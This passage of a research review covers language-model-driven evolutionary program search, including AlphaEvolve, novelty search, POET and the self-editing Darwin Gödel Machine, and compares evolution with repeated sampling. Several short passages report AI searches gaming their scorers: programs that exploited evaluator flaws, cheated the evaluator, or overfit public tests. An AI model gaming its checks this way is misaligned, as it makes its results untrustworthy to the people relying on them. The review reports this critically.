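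The version without evolution gave the language model the same starting program every time, which amounts to repeated sampling. It did clearly worse than the full system on both tasks. So did a version whose prompts left out the background on the problem. On the matrix task, performance also fell in three other cases:

- when a small language model wrote all the edits;
- when the search could change only the loss function and not the rest of the file;
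- when the language model could no longer revise the instructions in its own prompts.

The first comparison is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, at least on these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that keeping a large and varied population helps. The version without evolution also received no feedback about earlier attempts, and the paper does not test a simple alternative such as always editing the best program so far. Later studies have tested AlphaEvolve's successors against such baselines.

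### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

The original paper reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. For example, it raised the best known lower bound on the kissing number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account of 67 problems, describing failures as well as successes. The four researchers include the mathematician Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, who also helped develop AlphaEvolve.

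The evolved programs usually searched for a mathematical object. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. Calls to a language model are slow and expensive, but one call can produce a program that tests millions of objects with little computation. Programs that make large, rough improvements tend to do best early in the search, while later programs specialize in fine adjustments. Setting up a problem typically took no more than a few hours.

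For some problems, researchers wanted a general construction rather than a single record-setting solution. They scored each program on many sizes of the problem but showed the language model good solutions only for small sizes. Withholding the larger examples helped, apparently because it pushed the search toward simple patterns that also work at larger sizes.

A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. Over finite number systems, AlphaEvolve found slightly smaller Kakeya sets than the best known ones in three, four and five dimensions, though the main terms of the formulas for their size stayed the same. In three dimensions, another Google system, Deep Think, proved that a construction worked, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

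AlphaEvolve matched the literature on most of the 67 problems, improved on it in several, and fell short of known results in others. It performed worst when small improvements to a program did not change the score. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching pairs. As with the hidden string of 20 bits, the search needs a score that rewards getting closer. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas when people have lacked the time to try them all, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

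Experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users, and one piece of insightful advice in the prompt nearly always improved the outcome. The clearest example concerns Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew how to build a Nikodym set that omits about q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve did worse, finding sets that omit only about q log q points. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of 1.03 million.

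The researchers then ran the search again with only the hint that omitting q^1.5 points was possible, and no method for doing so. It immediately found sets that omit a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result in several different ways. A person who doesn't know the answer to an open problem cannot give such a hint with confidence, so tests on solved problems may overstate the system's ability if the prompts reveal what is achievable.

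In three dimensions and above, AlphaEvolve produced a Nikodym construction that was too complicated for Deep Think to analyze. The researchers simplified it by hand, added an idea from probability and obtained a better bound than any known before. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

Georgiev and colleagues also compared a cheap language model with an expensive one. On a fairly easy problem about how functions overlap with shifted copies of themselves, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but the expensive one cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. Many runs with the cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars in total. However, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets. Mixing in a weaker model sometimes worked better than using only the strongest, perhaps because it made the suggestions more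 varied.

Some searches exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem, and the researchers had to redesign the checks.

### Wider use by 2026

A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. Its other examples include:

- changes to a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%;
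- changes to a neural network for planning electricity grids, which raised the share of problems where it found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%;
- circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimized ones;
- a 20% reduction in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

The update also includes results from customers such as the logistics company FM Logistic, which improved its routes by 10.4% over an already optimized system. These figures show that the method is useful in many fields, but the update gives little information about the baselines, the number of attempts or what a skilled engineer with a coding agent would have achieved. In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced in July that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve,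 after a private preview that began the previous December.

Work outside Google is better documented. Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried program evolution on 11 problems in computer systems research (*Barbarians at the Gate*, 2025). They mainly used OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve's published ideas. The table shows six of the problems.

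| Problem | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running jobs on cheap, unreliable cloud machines | Best published policy | 7% greater savings on average |
| The same, across several regions | Researchers' adaptation of that policy | 26% lower cost |
| Placing AI models on GPUs | Published solution | 18.5% lower cost |
| Spreading a model's work evenly over GPUs | Unpublished program from a leading AI lab | Equally even, and two or five times as fast |
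| Moving data between clouds | Best published solution | Same cost |
| Compressing a model's weights | Existing method | Similar size, but 14.2% worse prediction |

Each search took between 40 minutes and 12 hours and cost at most $20. These figures exclude the time people spent preparing the problem and the evaluator, which ranged from a few hours to a few days. For the fourth problem, the paper reports a fivefold speedup in its text but a twofold speedup in its summary.

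The first problem involves scheduling jobs on spare machines, which cloud companies rent out at a discount of 60% to 90% but can take back at any moment. Moving a job to another machine takes time. The best published policy compares a job's progress with a steady schedule. If the job is behind, the policy takes any cheap machine available, even one that may disappear within minutes, so the job can lose time to repeated moves. The evolved policy tracks how stable the cheap machines have been recently, and waits if they seem unreliable and the deadline is far enough away.

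That policy appeared in round 389 of 400. Earlier rounds had added the record of recent availability, then safety margins, then finer distinctions between stable and unstable periods. The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, and the 7% figure comes from the full set. Different students ran the 11 studies with different settings and few controlled comparisons, so the results show what the whole system can do but not how much selection contributed.

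### Fewer samples, and evolving prompts

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), from Sakana AI, changes three parts of the loop to get good results from far fewer programs. First, it chooses parents using a weight, which is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the program's score, divided by one plus its number of children. A program with an average score and no children gets 0.5, while an excellent one with four children gets about 0.2, so the search moves on from programs it has already explored. Second, before testing a child, it compares the code with existing programs and asks a language model whether any near-copy is really new. Third, it learns during the run which of several language models produces the largest improvements, and uses that model more often. On a problem of fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's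 result after about 150 programs. Always choosing the best program as the parent worked well at first and then stalled, and always choosing the starting program did worst. When the search began with strong programs for coding contests, however, it improved them by only 2.3% on average and stayed close to the original methods.

GEPA evolves prompts, the written instructions for a language model, without changing the model's weights. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) run a system on a few tasks, then give a language model the full record, including the reasoning, error messages and scores, and have it work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, it joins the population. GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that are best on at least one task, rather than by average score. If one prompt solves eight problems out of ten and another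 solves only the remaining two, both can have descendants, and a later prompt may combine useful instructions from each. Across six tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6% on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. Error messages and reasoning contain much more information than the single reward GRPO receives for each answer. But Agrawal and colleagues gave GRPO 24,000 attempts, and note that developers often use hundreds of thousands, so GRPO might have caught up with a longer training run.

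### A cheap automatic evaluator

All of these systems depend on a program that can score candidates without human help. Romera-Paredes and colleagues listed three conditions for FunSearch: an efficient evaluator, scores that show degrees of improvement, and a small part of the program that can evolve separately. AlphaEvolve largely removed the need for a separate part by evolving whole files, and it allows tests that take many hours. Novikov and colleagues still exclude tasks that need experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, though the main score normally comes from running code.

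Cheng and colleagues chose computer systems because evaluators for them are easy to build. Researchers can easily check whether a scheduler has run every job and how long it took, and they often already have a simulator. The evaluator for spreading a model's work over GPUs was 168 lines long. An accurate simulator that takes little compute is much harder to build for something as complex as an operating system, and a program that does well in an inaccurate simulator may fail in practice.

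Without a simulator, even an efficient search can take too long. If each cloud policy had needed a month-long trial on real machines, with trials run one at a time, the 400 rounds would have taken 33 years instead of five hours.

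## Open-ended search and self-modifying agents

AlphaEvolve and similar systems rely on a score that rises as programs get closer to what the user wants. But even an accurate score can lead a search the wrong way, because the steps toward a hard goal often look nothing like the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when its wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backward. The paper calls an objective deceptive if following it leads the search into dead ends. Open-ended search tries to avoid them by rewarding something other than progress, or by changing the problem as the search goes on.

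### Selecting for novelty

Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behavior differs from behavior the search has already seen. The score is the average distance from the candidate's k nearest neighbors, which come from the current population and an archive of earlier novel candidates:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor. In their main experiment, they evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They defined a robot's behavior as its final position, and the distance between two behaviors as the squared distance between those positions. If k is 2, a robot that stops 1 unit from its nearest earlier stopping point and 3 units from the next nearest scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A robot that stops in a dead end where many others have stopped scores almost nothing, even if the dead end is right beside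 the goal.

The table shows how many runs solved each maze when the search chose parents by novelty, by closeness to the goal, or at random. The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and the correct path first leads well away from the goal.

| Parents chosen by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
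| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. Novelty search also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. Robots evolved for novelty traveled 4.04 meters on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for robots evolved for distance.

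The last column of the table shows the method's main weakness. With the walls gone, a robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search works when the environment limits the easy ways to behave differently, so that new behavior soon requires new skill.

Novelty search also depends on someone choosing a sensible description of behavior. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The search never uses the goal to choose parents, but the people who set it up knew that the robot's location mattered. They didn't need to know much more than that, since recording 200 positions along each robot's route worked about as well as recording only its final position.

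### Evolving the problems too

Novelty search leaves the maze unchanged. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved problems and solutions together. Their problems were two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and each course had its own neural network controlling a two-legged walker. The search started with flat ground and repeated three steps:

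1. Mutate courses whose walkers already do well, for example by widening the gaps. Keep a new course only if its first walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial. Give priority to courses unlike the existing ones.
2. Improve each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy, using 512 noisy copies per update.
3. From time to time, try the walkers on one another's courses, and replace a course's walker if a visitor does better.

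A course counted as solved when the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on them, with five runs per course. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these learned to move forward and then stop at the first serious obstacle.

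In POET, a walker can improve on its original course by training on another. One walker learned to shuffle along flat ground on its knees, which was good enough there. A copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it walked faster, used less energy and eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Without transfers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

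Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional curriculum, which made a course steadily harder until it matched one that POET had solved. With the same amount of computation, the curriculum often succeeded on the easiest category of these courses but not on the harder ones. These comparisons give POET an advantage, because every target was a course it had already created and solved. They are good evidence that unplanned detours can produce skills that direct training misses. But if someone needs a walker for one particular course, there is no guarantee that POET will ever produce that course or a similar one.

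### What counts as open-ended

Researchers had long used the term "open-ended" loosely, for systems that keep producing interesting new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it by what an observer can predict. The system produces a series of artifacts, such as designs, programs or trained agents. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

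- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose an observer who has seen ten aircraft designs predicts the 40th with an error of 5 and the 50th with an error of 6. After the observer has seen 30 designs, those errors fall to 3 and 4. The sequence is novel because later designs are harder to predict, and learnable because seeing more designs reduces the errors. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because the viewer soon learns all there is to know about static. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of noise, it stays novel but is no longer learnable.

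Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. They expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can handle every terrain its few obstacle settings can produce. Language models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended in this sense, since an observer could eventually learn to predict everything they produce.

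Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They reason that people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes them across a wide range of tasks must be able to do the same. This is plausible as a claim about what such a system could do, but it does not show that building one requires evolutionary search or that the system would use it. Their definition of open-endedness covers any source of new artifacts, and evolutionary algorithms are only one of the four routes they suggest, along with reinforcement learning, self-improvement and automatic task generation.

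### AI-generating algorithms and the problem of interest

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues for evolution-like methods. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one, and someone eventually has to combine dozens or hundreds of them. He proposes instead an AI-generating algorithm that would learn as much as possible for itself, including network architectures, learning algorithms and suitable training environments. POET was an early attempt to search for such environments.

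Clune points out that learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision. He also argues that his approach is the only one known to work, because natural evolution produced human intelligence. That proves the approach is possible, but not that anyone has enough computing power for it, and Clune himself calls the computation that evolution used "unfathomable." The historical trend is also less clear than it looked in 2019. One of his examples was the record-setting image classifier found by aging evolution, but interest in architecture search fell soon afterward. The language models that came to dominate AI learned their abilities from data, as he would have predicted, but mostly used an architecture that people had designed.

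Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that his approach was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first. He argued that it would be worth using even if the manual approach succeeded first, because an AI-generating algorithm could produce a much wider variety of minds than its designers could imagine, and people would want to study and learn from them. Unlike most arguments for evolutionary search, this one applies even if designers can build what they want directly.

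All such systems need a way to tell interesting novelty from trivial novelty. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that could spend forever learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. Every arrangement is new and learnable, but hardly any are worth learning. Formulas for novelty have not solved this, because a search finds ways to score well on them without doing anything worthwhile.

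OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and has the agent practice mostly those. One test, in a simplified version of Minecraft, mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 dull variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that practiced tasks at random or concentrated on those where their success rate was changing fastest. However, the 15 interesting tasks were chosen in advance, so the test shows that a language model can apply human taste but not that this taste leads to important discoveries.

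A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has language models write new tasks as code and compare each one with the most similar tasks in an archive. Open-ended search frees the designer from specifying a goal, but a person or a model trained on human writing still decides what is interesting enough to keep. Hughes and colleagues accept this in their definition, where the interesting features are those that the observer chooses to predict.

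### An agent that edits itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied archive-based search to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead.

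A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions. The DGM changes only the surrounding program. It starts with a simple agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Give another language model, OpenAI's o1, the record of a task that the parent failed, and ask for one general improvement to the agent.
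3. Have the parent make this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and test the strongest agents on up to 200 in total.
5. Add the child to the archive if it works at all, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection weight has the same form as ShinkaEvolve's. For an agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children, it is

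w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27. An agent that solves only 20% and has no children gets 0.05, so it still has some chance of being selected.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which are drawn from real Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best agent could view files by line and replace specific text. It also made several attempts at each task and had a language model choose among them, so part of the gain came from using more computation per task.

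Some of the improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when it used the two Claude models. Much of the Polyglot improvement may therefore have come from fixing problems o3-mini had with the original tools.

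Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the 50 tasks used during the search. The full system scored higher on those tasks than on the whole benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
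| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, one bad change could hold back everything that followed, and the search made almost no progress. Returning to weaker agents also seems to have helped, since the best SWE-bench agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents. Letting improved agents make the edits was useful too. In the full system, 51% of children could still edit code, compared with about a third when the original agent did the editing.

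The large gap between having an archive and having none is convincing, but the other differences are less certain. On Polyglot, the full system solved only four more problems out of 50 than the version that always edits the best agent. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no such spread for the simpler versions. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without an archive and the version without self-improvement each cost about $10,000. Some of the full system's advantage might disappear if every version had the same budget.

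### Later versions

Several groups have since changed how the search chooses parents or makes edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). For example, if agent A scores 50% and its two children score 30% and 34%, while agent B scores 40% and its children score 48% and 53%, the DGM would choose A almost twice as often as B. Averaging over each clade gives 38% for A and 47% for B, which suggests that B is the better parent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from the Huxley-Gödel work that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true long-term value of every clade would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested.

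The DGM has no crossover, so a useful tool invented in one branch does not reach the others. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience to address this. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this method as a form of crossover, in which agents from different branches take part in the same self-improvement step. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) adds a reviewer agent that assesses work before the full Polyglot test, and evolves the reviewer along with the coding agent.

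Hyperagents (2026) also make the procedure that produces the modifications editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits them with gains in more than one domain. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that Dream-RSI instead leaves the coding agent unchanged and improves the exploration policy, using simulations built from records of earlier searches.

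### The parts that stay fixed

The DGM cannot change its language models, its benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining the models because of the cost. As future work, they suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, which would make the system more like POET. Among later versions, Dream-RSI can revise its exploration policy, and Hyperagents can revise the procedure that produces their modifications. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine only replaces one rule for choosing parents with another, and the Red Queen version still uses Polyglot as the main test, although its reviewer can change.

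*A Relative-Computability Theory* derives a formal limit on self-modifying agents. If an agent has computable access to a fixed set of models, code and feedback, one unchanging program could simulate its whole search, including every self-edit. Self-editing therefore cannot let the agent solve problems that are uncomputable with those resources. This limit is weak in practice because it does not restrict how much faster or more reliable the agent can become.

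The fixed benchmark matters more, because an agent with a perfect score can no longer become a parent in the DGM, and nothing rewards an agent for doing something the benchmark does not test. Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + n) a novelty bonus, but it depends only on n, the agent's number of children, and not on how its behavior differs from that of other agents. A thousand near-identical agents with no children would all receive the full bonus. By the standards of novelty search or POET, the DGM is a conventional search for a higher score with a good archive, which may be what its users want but is far from open-ended.

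Investors have nevertheless put large sums into self-improving AI. Richard Socher's company Recursive raised $650 million and committed $410 million to a single computing deal with Amazon's cloud division (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). By December, it was valued at $4.65 billion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). The Chinese business site Huxiu counted more than $3 billion invested in such companies in the six months to October (*RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元*, 2026). It lists co-evolution as only one of their several technical approaches, so the total does not measure confidence in evolutionary search. Huxiu also reported that no company yet had a working loop in which AI improves the next AI, and that Recursive had not yet shown results that outsiders could verify.

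## How much selection adds over repeated sampling

AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers removed inheritance, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive. Neither test shows how a much simpler search would do with the same budget. Repeated sampling from a language model already involves variation and selection. Systems like AlphaEvolve add inheritance and methods for managing a population. A search can use inheritance without those methods, so the two additions need separate tests.

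### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in a single Python file. In independent sampling, a language model writes programs from the problem description alone, and the search keeps the best. In conditioned sampling, the model writes programs in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt also includes three programs and their results, chosen at random from the programs in the previous batch that ran without errors. After ten batches, the search starts again from nothing. Conditioned sampling therefore has inheritance, but a working program's score doesn't affect its chance of becoming a parent. The search uses scores only to choose which program to return at the end.

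All three methods were tested on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. The table shows six of the nine problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's results only for reference because its budget was probably much larger. The Heilbronn problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

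| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
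| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling won on two problems, tied on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. The kissing-number result is weak evidence for any of the methods, because all three searches fell far short of the earlier record of 592.

Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems from the ALE-Bench benchmark, where each method could write only 50 programs. Seeing earlier programs mattered more in ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where the baselines were compared with AIDE, a system built for such competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two of them, while conditioned sampling did so in six.

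The study's main weakness is that it ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem. A single run may not be representative. In a separate test on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a plainer prompt. The hints made both baselines worse, perhaps because the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

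Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how unreliable single runs are by running three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task of planning data transfers between clouds, one of them, EvoX, had the worst average result from a single run but the best result when each system kept the best of its 40. The best way to divide a budget also differed between systems. On another task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. Gideoni and colleagues' counts of four and six out of nine could easily have come out differently, though bad luck is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for ShinkaEvolve across so many tasks.

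### The search space sets the ceiling

On two of the nine problems, all the methods reached the same result, which suggests that they had found about the best answer the setup allowed. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by changing the setup of the uncertainty inequality, a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. The usual formulation builds each candidate function from four fixed terms, and the search chooses their weights. AlphaEvolve had used it to lower the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482, a much larger improvement than any method had achieved with four terms.

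Limiting the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1 shrank the search space, and all three methods then finished at the same score, 2.514. This resembles architecture search, where random search did nearly as well as evolution in spaces that people had already filled with reasonable designs.

In both fields, people chose the search space, and the search systems did not change it. A developer may gain more by reformulating one of these problems than by improving the search. But the finding is based on only one improved formulation and three restricted ones, and the methods did differ on the other seven original problems. Even in a better space, a search still has to find the eight weights.

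### Agent designs and noisy scores

Repeated sampling and evolution can both fail when the evaluator is noisy. Gideoni and colleagues used both methods to search for agent designs, which are programs that answer a mathematics question with up to ten calls to a small language model. They tested each design three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition, then tested the best design from each search on the 2025 questions.

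Every design that the searches chose did worse on the 2025 questions than a majority vote over several answers from the same model. Their accuracy fell by more than ten points from one year to the next, compared with about five for the majority vote. Some of that drop came from harder questions, but much of it came from selecting designs that had scored well by luck. Suppose 50 designs all have a true accuracy of 40%, and the evaluator scores each one on 90 independent questions. The standard error of each score is about five points, so the best of the 50 will typically score a little over 50%.

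After ten fresh evaluations of each chosen design, the one from ShinkaEvolve had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling, which is no advantage. Testing designs more carefully helped more than changing the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising designs before choosing one, independent sampling found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. Inheritance cannot make up for an evaluator that often misranks candidates, and it may pass the errors on to later generations.

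### Inside 121 runs

Final scores do not show which parts of an evolutionary run were useful. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues therefore recorded every program and prompt in 121 runs of four systems: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX. The runs lasted 100 rounds each and covered 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from ALE-Bench.

The winning programs typically descended from the starting program in only six steps in mathematics and four on the contest problems. On the contest problems, the best program usually appeared about halfway through the run. Most rounds went to branches that contributed nothing to the winner. Some waste is normal in any search that explores, but it means these runs had much less cumulative selection than their 100 rounds suggest.

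About 30% of the lines the language models added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, typically about five rounds earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Restoring a line can be right if deleting it was a mistake, but this much repetition suggests that the models often retried what the search had already discarded.

The most common edits changed numerical settings, but other edits, such as replacing the algorithm or adding a software library, were more likely to raise the score. To see whether the numerical work could be done with fewer resources, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their settings by Bayesian optimization, a standard technique that uses earlier results to choose the next values to try. With only 24 tests per program, the tuned version matched or beat the full run's best score in 13 of 15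 cases. In one Heilbronn run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 in 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

The test shows that the later rounds were often an inefficient way to adjust numbers. It does not show that inheritance was unnecessary, because those programs already contained whatever evolution had found by that point. For such problems, it would be sensible to evolve a program's structure for a while and then tune its settings with a numerical optimizer.

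Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the exact prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The models almost never wrote the same program again, and the typical new program's score was 76% of the original's. So even within an evolutionary run, a record depends partly on drawing many samples from the same prompt and keeping the best.

Some of the gains came from overfitting. ALE-Bench has public tests, which a search can use, and private tests for final scoring. When the researchers rescored 30 run-problem pairs on the private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their scored problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so neither the task nor evolutionary search in general explains the failure.

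### Equal programs or equal tokens

Comparisons usually give evolution and repeated sampling the same number of programs. This favors evolution if the language model uses most of the compute, because evolutionary prompts include earlier programs as well as the task and are therefore longer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using logs of 600 runs. Each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in the evolutionary systems and 4,000 to 6,000 in repeated sampling. With equal numbers of programs, evolution had nearly six times the token budget on average.

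The researchers then gave evolution and repeated sampling the same number of tokens and excluded programs that cheated the evaluator. In 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, evolution did at most 5% better than sampling, and in one of those 12 it did slightly worse. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution did 23% to 28% better. Gideoni and colleagues also found that independent sampling did worst of their three methods on that problem.

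Sampling often comes close to evolution's results with much less effort, but a lead of a few percent can still matter to people who use these systems to break records. On circle packing, evolution led sampling by 1% to 4%, whereas AlphaEvolve had beaten the previous record by less than 0.1%. The last doubling of the number of samples brought no measurable improvement on that task, so sampling had stalled well below the best known packings. The comparison ended because the pool of samples ran out. The evolutionary systems were still improving at that point, and Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds.

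If each test of a program takes an hour on a GPU, a longer prompt adds little to the total compute, so it is fairer to compare methods by the number of programs tested than by the number of tokens used.

### Where inheritance wins

Pirazzini and Lange (2026) directly compared evolution, restarts and random sampling in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. They searched for the fastest program that was accurate enough for least squares, the standard method of fitting a line or a more complex linear formula to data. Each search produced 200 programs in one long ShinkaEvolve run, in two, five or ten shorter runs, or in 200 independent attempts to improve the same starting program.

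On a task with 20,000 × 1,000 matrices, the best of 200 independent attempts ran 1.48 times as fast as the starting program, and the best program from the long evolutionary run ran 1.71 times as fast. Ten short runs did about as well as one long run.

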